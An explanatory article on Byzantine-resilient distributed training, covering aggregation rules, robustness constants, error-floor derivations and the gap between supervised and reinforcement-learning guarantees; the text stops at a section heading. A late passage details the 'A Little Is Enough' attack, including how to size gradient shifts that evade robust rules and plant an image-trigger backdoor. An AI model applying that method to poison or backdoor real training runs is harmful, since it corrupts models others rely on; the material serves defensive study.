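# Byzantine-resilient distributed learning: what its i.i.d. and exact-gradient assumptions cover, and why it does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning

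## Training a shared model when some workers send false updates

Byzantine-resilient distributed learning is the study of how to train one model across many machines when some of them may send arbitrary false updates. Engineers split training across machines because datasets and models have outgrown single computers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) mentions an image classifier for which Google reportedly used 16,000 processors in 2012. With that many machines, some will crash, stall or miscalculate. Federated learning, in which phones and other private devices train a shared model without handing over their data, adds the risk of sabotage. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) points out that an outside attacker can easily reprogram such a device. A machine that sends false updates is called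 Byzantine whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

In the standard defence, the server combines the machines' updates with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far outlying updates can pull the result, instead of averaging them. Theorems bound the remaining damage under assumptions about the honest machines. A training run that breaks a theorem's assumptions loses its guarantee, however well the method did in experiments. Researchers developed most of this theory for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its own actions bring, breaks more of the assumptions than supervised learning does.

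### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, the parameter vector θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which θ would have to move to make the loss grow fastest. Training moves θ the other way. In distributed stochastic gradient descent, one server and n workers repeat the following round:

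1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker i draws one data point or a small batch from its own data, computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss there, and sends gᵢ back. A Byzantine worker sends any vector at all.
3. The server combines the n vectors with an aggregation rule F and takes a step of size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

In ordinary training, F is the plain average. The rounds are synchronous, so the server detects when a worker sends nothing. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, it replaces the missing update with a vector of zeros.

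Write H for the set of honest workers and pᵢ for the distribution from which worker i's data come. The goal, in the formulation of Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, is to minimise the average loss of the honest workers:

R(θ) = (1/|H|) · Σ_{i∈H} E_{z∼pᵢ}[ℓ(θ; z)]

In a run with n = 20 workers, of which b = 4 are Byzantine (many papers write f or q for b), the goal is to minimise the average of the 16 honest workers' losses. The server may know that at most 4 workers are Byzantine, but it does not know which ones, so it cannot compute this average.

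Differences between honest agents cause problems even when nothing is random. In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) gave each agent in a fully connected network its own convex cost function of one variable. They proved that no algorithm can minimise the honest average exactly for all such functions if even one agent may be Byzantine. A Byzantine agent can follow the algorithm exactly but use an invented cost function, and the other agents cannot distinguish it from an honest agent with unusual data. An algorithm can still minimise some weighted average of the honest cost functions. With 16 honest agents and 4 Byzantine ones, it can guarantee a non-zero weight to at most 12 of the 16. If all honest agents share the same cost function, every weighting has the same minimum and the problem disappears, which partly explains why so many theorems assume that honest workers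 hold similar data.

### What a Byzantine worker may do

The attacker in this threat model is deliberately strong. Byzantine workers may collude, send any message, and know the aggregation rule and everything the honest workers send. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker know all the training data and the server's random draws, and choose a different set of workers to control in each round.

The setting assumes an honest server. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) also assumes that Byzantine workers cannot make other workers faulty, falsify those workers' messages or block their traffic with the server. Byzantine workers must be a minority, since no algorithm can give a general guarantee once they make up half of the total. In a group of 20, at most 9 can be Byzantine.

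Data poisoning is a weaker threat than Byzantine workers. A poisoned worker follows the prescribed algorithm and computes real gradients, but on data that an attacker corrupted before training began. A guarantee against data poisoning therefore does not cover a Byzantine worker, which can send a made-up gradient. Boudou and colleagues compared how much each threat makes a trained model depend on single training examples, which affects how well the model does on new data. For convex losses, they proved that Byzantine workers can do strictly more harm when they make up at least a third of the group. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, they have an upper bound on the harm but no strong lower bound, so the gap is unproven.

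### Why the plain average fails

Suppose that the model has a single parameter, so that each gradient is one number, and that 19 of the 20 workers send 1. An attacker who controls the last worker and wants the average to come out at −5 has it send

20 × (−5) − 19 × 1 = −119

and the server computes (19 − 119)/20 = −5. Any other target works the same way. In general, to bring the average to a vector U, the worker sends nU minus the sum of the other workers' vectors. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every linear combination in which each worker has a non-zero weight, so unequal weights do not help. Nor does the attack need perfect knowledge: if the attacker misjudges the sum of the other messages by some amount, the average misses its target by only a twentieth of that amount.

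A server might catch −119 among a row of ones, but four colluding workers can do harm with less extreme values. If the 16 honest workers send 1 and the 4 Byzantine workers each send −4, the average is exactly 0 and training stops. If the Byzantine workers each send −9, the average is −1 and the model gets worse as fast as it should have improved. Honest gradients often vary widely, so a −4 may not look strange. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) also note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that moderate values are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy considerably.

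Chen and colleagues observe that averaging over a random subset of the workers also fails, because their attacker knows which subset the server will draw. Giving the bad worker a weight of zero would work, but the server would have to know which worker is bad. The remaining option is a nonlinear rule, such as a median.

### From generals to gradients

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors who may do anything. The paper shows that with unsigned messages the loyal generals can agree on a plan only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. A worker cannot do this when it sends a single message to a trusted server, which is why the limit for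 server-based learning is a half. Feng and colleagues applied a median-based method to distributed learning in 2014, and Su and Vaidya brought the Byzantine problem to optimisation in 2015. In 2017, two papers, one by Blanchard and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, extended it to gradient descent. The older remedy, in which all machines repeat and agree on the same computation, was a poor fit. Blanchard and colleagues explain that it either makes every worker do all the work or leaves the workers voting on an update that they cannot check. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) credits work from 2021 with a cleaner view of the problem, in which robust gradient-based learning is equivalent to estimating the mean of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest.

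### Four assumptions about the honest workers

"i.i.d." stands for "independent and identically distributed". In this literature the phrase bundles three assumptions that can fail separately.

The data have the *same distribution at every worker* if pᵢ is the same for all honest i. Data from phone keyboards don't meet this condition. When one owner texts friends in Portuguese and another drafts contracts in English, their honest gradients point in different directions.

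Samples are *independent over time* if, once the distribution is known, a worker's current sample gives no information about its next one. Frames from a camera on a moving car are not independent, because each is nearly a copy of the one before. A thousand such frames hold far less information than a thousand photographs of unrelated streets.

The distribution is *unchanging* if pᵢ stays the same in every round. This fails for a spam filter that keeps learning while in use, because spammers rewrite their messages once the filter starts to catch them.

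A fourth assumption, separate from those grouped under i.i.d., is that workers send *exact gradients*. A gradient is exact, or deterministic, if the worker computes it without sampling noise, either from all of its data or from a known function. A worker that holds a million photographs but uses only 64 of them per round does not meet this assumption. Most large-scale training uses samples in this way.

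The early papers combined these assumptions in different ways:

| Work | Same distribution at every worker | Independent samples | Unchanging distribution | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Vaidya | No, each agent has its own cost function | No sampling | Cost functions stay fixed | Yes |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Yes | Yes, fresh draws each round | Yes | No, noisy but unbiased estimates |
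| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the data that each worker holds |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the data that each worker holds |
| Boudou and colleagues | No | Yes, within each worker | Yes | Either |

In the rows for Chen and for Yin, "exact" means that each worker uses all of its stored data in every round, so no new noise enters during training. The gradient still differs from the one that unlimited data would give, because the stored data are a finite sample.

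Most of the earlier methods surveyed in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) assume that data are i.i.d. across all nodes. Papers that allow sampling noise may restrict it severely. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) criticises several earlier guarantees for relying on noise conditions, such as an absolute bound or a vanishing variance, that even a Gaussian distribution does not satisfy. By the time of Boudou and colleagues, the theory could handle workers with different data and noisy gradients, but it still assumed that each worker's data were drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

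### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the learner is an agent in an environment. At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as a delivery robot's position and battery charge, and chooses an *action*, such as turning left. The environment returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy:

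V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Estimating V for a fixed policy is called *policy evaluation*. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a multi-agent version in which every agent sees the same states but only its own reward, and r is the average reward of the honest agents. There is no server, so agents send their current estimates to their neighbours in a network, and Byzantine agents can send arbitrary values.

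### The claim that supervised methods do not carry over

Wu and colleagues name three existing types of decentralised Byzantine-resilient methods: subgradient methods with a total-variation penalty, BRIDGE, and MOZI. They write that all three target supervised learning "either in i.i.d. or deterministic settings". Policy evaluation fits neither description, since the agents' rewards differ and the states arrive as one connected trajectory. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing Byzantine-resilient algorithms cannot be applied to it.

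That conclusion more plausibly means that the proofs for supervised algorithms do not apply to reinforcement learning, so anyone who moves a supervised method across loses its guarantee until someone proves a new one. It probably does not mean that the algorithms themselves would be useless there, since the paper's own method, Byrd-TD, borrows its aggregation rule, the trimmed mean, from supervised work. The focus on proofs also matches the table above, where the assumptions that fit a trajectory least well, independence and an unchanging distribution, are the ones the supervised papers kept whenever they sampled data.

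Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still separate Byzantine-resilient deterministic optimisation and stochastic optimisation on i.i.d. data from the non-i.i.d. setting. They say only that the non-i.i.d. setting brings additional difficulties, not that the older methods are inapplicable to it. They use "non-i.i.d." mainly for agents whose rewards differ, whereas the analysis of Wu and colleagues also has to deal with samples that depend on one another over time. A theorem for "non-i.i.d. data" may therefore relax only one of the three assumptions.

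## Choosing an aggregation rule and reading its guarantee

A guarantee for Byzantine-resilient training depends on two arguments. The first bounds the distance between the aggregation rule's output and the average of the honest messages. The second shows that gradient descent still makes progress when every update is off by up to that much. In the modern theory, the first bound is geometric and holds for any vectors, so assumptions about data enter only in the second argument. The proofs of 2017 and 2018 did not separate the two arguments, which made the rules themselves appear to need i.i.d. data.

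### Five rules applied to seven numbers

In an example with one parameter and seven workers, the five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the two Byzantine workers send −10 each. The target is the honest average, 1.0. The plain average of all seven numbers is −15/7, or about −2.14, which would move the model the wrong way.

The *coordinate-wise median* handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the values it received for that parameter and keeps the middle one. Here the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. While honest workers are a majority, the median always lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the Byzantine ones are. When the model has many parameters, however, the rule can stop training even if every worker is honest. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each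 coordinate is 0, although the average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

The *trimmed mean* also works one coordinate at a time. The server sorts the values, drops the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the rest. With b = 2, it drops both −10s, one of the 1.0s and the 1.1, then averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to get 0.97. The result is slightly low because the server dropped two honest values from the top and none from the bottom. It would be the same if the Byzantine workers had sent 0.89 instead of −10, because those values would still be the two smallest and would still be dropped.

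The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, each treated as a whole vector. Because it adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, a message a million units away pulls on the result no harder than one ten units away in the same direction. For single numbers it equals the ordinary median, so the example gives 1.0 again. For the three vectors above it gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the right answer. No formula gives it directly, so the server approximates it by starting from a guess, averaging the messages with more weight on the nearer ones, and repeating from the new point.

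*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the single message with the lowest score. The server scores each message by adding up the squared distances to its n − b − 2 closest other messages. In the example, each message has three such neighbours. A message of 1.0 has two neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 0.1, for a score of 0.01. The messages 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.03 each. A message of −10 has only the other Byzantine message nearby, so its other two neighbours are 0.9 and 1.0, and its score is about 240. Krum therefore outputs 1.0.

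The score must include only near neighbours, because otherwise two Byzantine workers can collude to control the server's choice. Suppose the server chose the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One Byzantine worker could send −100 and the other −15.83, which is then the average of all seven messages. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server would choose −15.83. The server could instead examine every subset of n − b messages and keep the most compact one. This resists such collusion, but the server would have to examine 4,845 subsets for 20 workers with 4 Byzantine, and more than 10²⁰ for 100 workers with 20 Byzantine.

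*Centred clipping* keeps every message but limits its influence. The server starts from a reference point, usually the previous round's result. It subtracts this point from each message, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and moves the reference point by the average of the resulting differences. It may repeat this several times. With a reference point of 0.8 and τ = 0.2, each −10 counts as a difference of −0.2, and one pass moves the point to 0.87. Further passes bring it to 0.92, where it stops because the two clipped differences cancel the honest ones. With τ = 0.5, the point stays at 0.8.

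Karimireddy, He and Jaggi did not see that sensitivity to τ in their experiments in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). They tried τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five passes and found that the final accuracy hardly depended on τ or the number of passes. A radius of 1,000 clips almost nothing unless the messages are very long, so we may learn little from this test about attackers who send huge vectors.

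| Rule | Result in the example | Server's work per round (n workers, d parameters) | Byzantine workers tolerated out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.14 | nd | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | nd | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | nd log n | 9 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | nd + d/ε², for accuracy ε | 9 |
| Krum | 1.0 | n²(d + log n) | 8 |
| Centred clipping | 0.92 for τ = 0.2 | nd for each pass | A minority, with an error that grows with τ |

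The compute estimates leave out constant factors. Most come from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), and Krum's is from Blanchard and colleagues, whose proof needs 2b + 2 < n. With 20 workers and a billion parameters, the median processes 20 billion numbers per round, while Krum compares 190 pairs of billion-number vectors. Krum also discards 19 of the 20 messages. A variant, m-Krum, runs the selection m times, removing the winner each time, and then averages the winners. This takes m times the computation.

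The trimmed mean and Krum need the assumed number of Byzantine workers, b, as an input, whereas the median and the geometric median do not. If the engineers in the example had planned for one Byzantine worker instead of two, the trimmed mean would have dropped only one −10 and come out at −1.22.

### What the first guarantees assumed and proved

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's average output is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient when honest workers send i.i.d. gradients that are correct on average. The proof also requires the noise in each honest message to be small compared with the true gradient. For 20 workers with 4 Byzantine, the true gradient must be more than about 9.5 times as long as the typical error in one honest message. If the typical error in a single-example gradient is as long as the true gradient, each worker needs batches of at least 92 examples.

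No fixed batch size meets this condition for a whole training run. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise generally does not, so the noise eventually becomes large enough relative to the gradient to mask Byzantine workers' updates. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, but nothing about what happens inside it.

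In 2017, Chen, Su and Xu proposed a rule in which the server divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. With 20 workers in ten pairs, 4 Byzantine workers can corrupt at most four of the ten averages. For i.i.d. data and strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, they proved that the error in the learned parameters is at most about √b times the best error achievable without attackers. That factor is 2 in the running example, where b = 4.

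Yin and colleagues sharpened this in 2018 for the median and the trimmed mean. If each of the n workers holds N examples from the same distribution, the error of the trimmed mean for strongly convex losses is of order

(b/n)/√N + 1/√(nN)

up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of parameters. The term 1/√(nN) is the error that remains without any attackers, and (b/n)/√N is the price of the Byzantine workers. The median has an extra term of order 1/N. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, both terms of the trimmed mean's error come to about 0.002. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from those same factors.

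Both terms shrink to zero as the workers gather more data because the honest workers all sample from the same distribution. With large samples, any two of them compute nearly the same gradient, so a Byzantine worker can deviate only slightly without standing out. When the distributions differ, more data makes each worker's gradient more precise but does not remove the gap between the gradients.

### One number for every rule

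Current theory describes an aggregation rule by a single constant. Allouah and colleagues call a rule F (b, κ)-robust if, for *any* n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and *any* set S of n − b of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. On the left is the rule's squared error, and on the right is κ times the spread of the vectors in S, meaning their mean squared distance from their own average. The inequality must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which n − b workers are honest. Whichever group it turns out to be, the output has to be close to that group's average.

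This definition does not refer to data, distributions, independence or gradients, so a rule's proven κ holds whatever the vectors represent and wherever they came from. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, for example, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) apply the same definition to vectors that the server reconstructs from compressed messages.

The trimmed mean shows how such a proof works without data assumptions. If some Byzantine values survive the trimming, at least that many honest values must have been trimmed from each end. One can therefore pair each Byzantine survivor with a trimmed honest value at least as far from the honest average, so the survivors' total error cannot exceed the spread the honest values already had. Because the argument holds for each coordinate and the squared errors add across coordinates, the constant does not depend on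 the number of parameters.

No rule can have κ below b/(n − 2b), which is 4/12, or 1/3, with 20 workers and b = 4. To see why in this case, suppose 16 workers send 0 and 4 send 1. If the 4 that send 1 are Byzantine, the honest messages are all 0 and have no spread, so the definition requires an output of exactly 0. But the Byzantine workers could instead be 4 of those that send 0. The honest messages are then twelve 0s and four 1s, with an average of 1/4 and a spread of 3/16. The rule receives the same messages in both cases, so its output is still 0. Its squared error is now 1/16, so κ must be at least (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3.

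With the same messages, the rule introduces error even when nobody attacks. If all 20 workers are honest, the true average is 0.2 but the output is still 0, so the squared error is a quarter of the spread. In general, this error is at least b/(n − b) times the spread for any (b, κ)-robust rule, so setting b higher than the number of Byzantine workers a system is likely to have makes ordinary training less accurate.

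Allouah and colleagues proved the values below. Their version of Krum discards b vectors when computing each score, instead of b + 1, which lets it tolerate any minority of Byzantine workers.

| Rule | Proven κ, with r = b/(n − 2b) | 20 workers, b = 4 | 20 workers, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| Median and geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.46 |
| Krum (modified) | 6(1 + r) | 8.00 | 6.33 |
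| Limit for any rule | r | 0.33 | 0.06 |

These are upper bounds, and a rule's true constant may be smaller. If eight honest workers send −1, and the other eight honest workers and all four Byzantine workers send 1, the honest average is 0 with a spread of 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all output the majority value, 1, so their κ is at least 1. With a single Byzantine worker, a similar example shows that κ is at least 0.9 for these three rules. The trimmed mean's κ is then at most 0.35, so it is provably better in the worst case when attackers are rare. At b = 4, the trimmed mean's upper bound of 2.67 is above the other rules' lower bound of 1, so the proofs do not settle the ranking. Processing the messages before aggregation can reduce the other rules' κ to the trimmed mean's order of magnitude.

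The table omits centred clipping, which cannot satisfy the definition when its radius, starting point and number of passes are fixed. If every worker sends 100, the spread is zero, so under the definition the output must be exactly 100. But a server that starts at 0 with radius τ = 1 and makes five passes can reach at most 5. A guarantee for centred clipping therefore needs extra conditions on the starting point and radius, and a theorem stated for "any (b, κ)-robust rule" does not automatically cover it.

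A smaller κ also doesn't guarantee better results against a particular attack. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and gave each honest worker very different data. Without attackers, accuracy was 98%. They then tested each rule against five attacks. Under the worst attack for each rule, accuracy fell to 58% with the geometric median, 27% with the trimmed mean, 19% with the median and 10% with Krum, which is no better than guessing. The geometric median beat the trimmed mean despite its larger κ bound, and did far better than the median, which has the same bound. κ covers the worst possible arrangement of vectors, which five attacks on one task may not produce.

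### From κ to an error floor in three steps

A short derivation turns a bound on the aggregation error into a guarantee about training. Assume exact gradients, and let R be the average loss of the honest workers, as before. R is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. Let v be the rule's output in round t, and let the server use step size η = 1/L, so that θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − v/L.

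1. **The loss falls by smoothness.** For an L-smooth loss, one update satisfies

   R(θₜ₊₁) ≤ R(θₜ) − (1/2L)‖∇R(θₜ)‖² + (1/2L)‖v − ∇R(θₜ)‖²

The middle term is the progress that a step using the true gradient would guarantee, and the last term is the damage from using v instead.

2. **The honest average is the gradient of that loss.** R is the average of the honest losses and every honest worker sends the exact gradient of its own loss, so the average of the honest messages is ∇R(θₜ). The distance between v and ∇R(θₜ) is therefore the aggregation error, and (b, κ)-robustness applies: ‖v − ∇R(θₜ)‖² is at most κ times the spread of the honest gradients.

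3. **The spread of the honest gradients is limited.** The assumption is that constants G and B exist such that, at every θ,

   (1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Rᵢ(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇R(θ)‖²

   where Rᵢ is worker i's own loss. G² is the disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero, and B² lets the disagreement grow where the gradient is long.

Putting the bounds from Steps 2 and 3 into Step 1 gives

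R(θₜ₊₁) ≤ R(θₜ) − (1/2L) · [(1 − κB²)‖∇R(θₜ)‖² − κG²]

If κB² < 1, the loss is certain to fall as long as the squared gradient is larger than

κG²/(1 − κB²)

Below that level, called the error floor, the Byzantine workers may be able to cancel all progress. Summing the inequality over T rounds shows that the average squared gradient is at most the floor plus 2L(R(θ₀) − R*)/((1 − κB²)T), where R* is the lowest possible loss. As T grows, the extra term vanishes and the bound approaches the floor.

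Step 1 assumes a smooth loss that stays the same from round to round, so that progress in one round counts towards the next. Step 2 assumes that the honest messages average to the gradient of that loss at the current parameters. Step 3 requires a limit on how much honest workers disagree. The aggregation rule contributes only κ. None of the steps assumes independent samples, because the workers don't sample, and their data may differ as long as G and B exist.

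Suppose the 20 workers use the trimmed mean, with its proven κ of 2.67. If B = 0, the floor is 2.67G², so the guarantee allows a final squared gradient larger than the disagreement among honest workers. If B² = 0.25, then κB² is 2/3 and the floor rises to 8G². At B² = 0.375, the denominator reaches zero and the theorem gives no bound. A rule that attained the limit of κ = 1/3 would have a floor of only 0.36G² at B² = 0.25 and would keep a guarantee up to B² = 3. So when a published guarantee seems useless for a planned run, part of the problem may be a loose constant for the rule rather than the data.

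Part of the floor, however, comes from the problem itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that every algorithm, whatever its aggregation rule, can be left with an excess loss of at least

(1/8μ) · bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b)

on strongly convex problems, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. Their proof gives the server 20 workers, so to speak, of which two different groups of 16 could be the honest ones, and chooses the loss functions so that any model is bad for at least one group. Substituting the smallest possible κ, b/(n − 2b), into the floor from the three steps gives exactly bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b). The simple derivation therefore loses nothing but a constant factor, provided the rule has the best possible κ.

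The floor limits the gradient, but a small gradient does not always mean a small loss, because a model can be on a plateau or at a saddle point. To bound the loss as well, theorems often add the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the excess loss to be at most the squared gradient norm divided by 2μ everywhere. Neural-network losses need not satisfy this condition.

The guarantee bounds an average over T rounds, which implies that at least one model in the run is good, but the server cannot identify that model because it does not have access to ∇R. For B = 0, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues had the server keep the model whose aggregated update was shortest, and proved a bound of 4κG² plus a vanishing term for that model.

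### Adding mini-batch noise

When workers compute gradients on small samples, Step 2 no longer holds as stated, because the average of the honest messages equals ∇R only in expectation. The honest messages also vary more, since each has its own sampling error. Li and colleagues point out that this noise can make the aggregation error large even when the data are i.i.d.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove a bound that covers noise and differing data together for every (b, κ)-robust rule. With σ² as the largest variance of an honest worker's gradient and Δ₀ = R(θ₀) − R*, the average expected squared gradient over T rounds is of order

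(Δ₀ + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κG²/(1 − κB²) + κσ²/(1 − κB²)

The floor from the three steps accounts for differences in the workers' data. Gradient noise adds a second term, κσ²/(1 − κB²), which has the same form with σ² in place of G², because aggregation error depends on how far apart the honest messages are, whatever the cause. Setting σ² to zero recovers the exact-gradient floor. The noise term dominates whenever one worker's gradients vary more from batch to batch than the workers' true gradients differ from each other.

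Noise leaves a permanent error because the aggregation rule's error can point the same way in every round. Byzantine workers can hide within the spread of the noisy messages and keep pushing in one direction. The sampling error of the honest average points in different directions in different rounds, so smaller steps let it cancel, as in ordinary training. This sampling error accounts for the σ² in the term that shrinks with √T. Larger batches reduce σ², and momentum, in which workers send running averages of their gradients, can remove the σ² term from the permanent error.

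Ruan and colleagues also show that no guarantee based only on a rule's κ can improve on either floor term. They construct an artificial aggregation rule that errs by as much as κ permits, always in a harmful direction, and a training problem on which that rule ends up at the floor. A specific rule such as the trimmed mean could still do better than its κ suggests, and a theorem about that particular rule could prove it.

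The bound's order notation leaves out constants, including the smoothness L, so one cannot calculate a run's final error from G, B and σ alone. The bound also requires the step size to be at most δ/L for some δ below 1/4, and κB² to be below (1 − 4δ)/(1 + 2δ), which approaches 1 only when the steps are very small. At δ = 0.1, κB² must be below 0.5. In the running example with the trimmed mean, B² must then be below 0.19, half the limit from the exact-gradient derivation.

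Ruan and colleagues describe the setting as one of general data heterogeneity, but of the three assumptions behind i.i.d., the theorem drops only the one that honest workers have identical distributions. Each worker's distribution must still stay fixed for the whole run. Every honest gradient must also be an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that worker's loss at the current parameters, with a variance of at most σ² at all parameters training reaches, and the errors of different workers must be independent.

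## Checking whether the method assumes exact gradients

A theorem proved for exact gradients does not cover mini-batch training, because it leaves out the gradient noise that can hide an attack. Typically, its assumptions include the word "deterministic" or "full-batch", and its bound has no σ² term.

### When a majority vote is enough

If the 16 honest workers in the running example hold the same data and compute exact gradients, they all send the same vector. The server can then adopt the most common vector, and the 4 Byzantine workers cannot change the result. Every (b, κ)-robust rule also returns this vector, because its error is at most κ times the spread of the honest messages, which is zero here.

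An operator can create this situation by giving several workers the same mini-batch, so that honest workers return the same gradient apart from rounding. To outvote 4 colluding workers, the operator has to send each batch to 9 workers, which multiplies the computation by nine. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* notes that redundancy schemes like this suit a data centre, where one operator controls every worker, but not federated learning.

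### How a false message hides in mini-batch noise

Suppose instead that the 20 workers draw mini-batches from one shared distribution, the model has one parameter, and the true gradient is 1. Let the noise variance σ² be 9, so the standard deviation is 3. If the noise is normal, about 6 of the 16 honest workers send a negative number in a typical round. If a Byzantine worker sends −2, that value is one standard deviation below the mean and looks like one an honest worker could have sent.

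Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, based an attack on this. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and every Byzantine worker sends the mean shifted by z standard deviations in a harmful direction. When all workers sample from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate both quantities from the corrupted workers' own data, without seeing the honest messages, so i.i.d. data help the attacker as well as the defence.

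Baruch and colleagues set the size of the shift by calculating how far a block of identical false values can move and still contain the median. With 24 corrupt workers out of 50, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs 2 honest workers whose values lie even further out. They use z = 1.75, the point below which 48/50 of a standard normal distribution lies. But 24/26 seems the better fraction because only 26 workers are honest, and it gives z of about 1.43.

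In the running example, the attacker needs 7 of the 16 honest workers to send values further out than its own, so z can be at most 0.16. The Byzantine workers then send about 0.53 instead of 1, the median is near 0.53 in a typical round, and progress roughly halves. Once the true gradient has shrunk to 0.47, the median is about 0 and training stalls.

Krum does worse. The expected squared distance between two honest messages is 2σ², because each carries its own noise. A false message carries none, so its expected squared distance from an honest message is (1 + z²)σ², which is smaller than 2σ² for any z below 1. In the running example, Krum scores each message by adding up its squared distances to 14 neighbours. When the model has so many parameters that distances stay close to their expected values, an honest message scores about 28σ². A false one scores 11(1 + z²)σ², because 3 of its neighbours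 are identical false messages at distance zero. Krum therefore selects a Byzantine message for any z up to about 1.2.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 51 workers and a network of about a million parameters. 20% of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The reported accuracy drops must be relative, because Krum's 66% drop is larger than the 59.6% accuracy the network reached without an attack, so the last column converts them on that basis.

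| Server's rule | Fall in accuracy under attack | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean (keeps the values nearest the median) | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan (selects messages with Krum, then trims) | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift. When a fifth of the workers were corrupt, they moved the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. The average is still a poor choice because a single worker can move it to any value. Krum's accuracy fell by 33% with only 5% of the workers corrupt. Even a shift of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to plant a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model give the attacker's answer. With 12 corrupt workers, a bright patch in the corner of an image produced the attacker's label more than 80% of the time under all three robust rules, while accuracy on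 ordinary images stayed between 52% and 56%.

The shifts in the accuracy tests were larger than the sizing rule allows. For 12 corrupt workers out of 51, the rule gives about 0.6 standard deviations, but the tests on handwritten digits used 1.5. The attack evidently works without controlling the median, so the rule is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker can do. The CIFAR-10 network was also weak, and Baruch and colleagues attribute the greater damage there to workers disagreeing more on a harder task. With an easier task or a larger batch, workers disagree less and the attack can do less damage.

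In the public NeurIPS 2019 reviews of *A Little Is Enough*, a reviewer asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. In a sense it is, since Krum's proof already required the noise to be small compared with the true gradient. But the experiments show that ordinary training violates that condition by enough to matter, which nobody could have learned from the theorem alone.

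Gradient noise can make a median fail even when no worker is malicious. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained a digit classifier on 16 honest workers with batches of one image. Each class in the data was half as common as the one before. Most gradients in any round came from the two most common classes, so the median and the geometric median reflected those classes and left out the other eight. Accuracy stopped at 75%, which was the two classes' share of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited to that accuracy.

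### Why a rule without memory keeps an error

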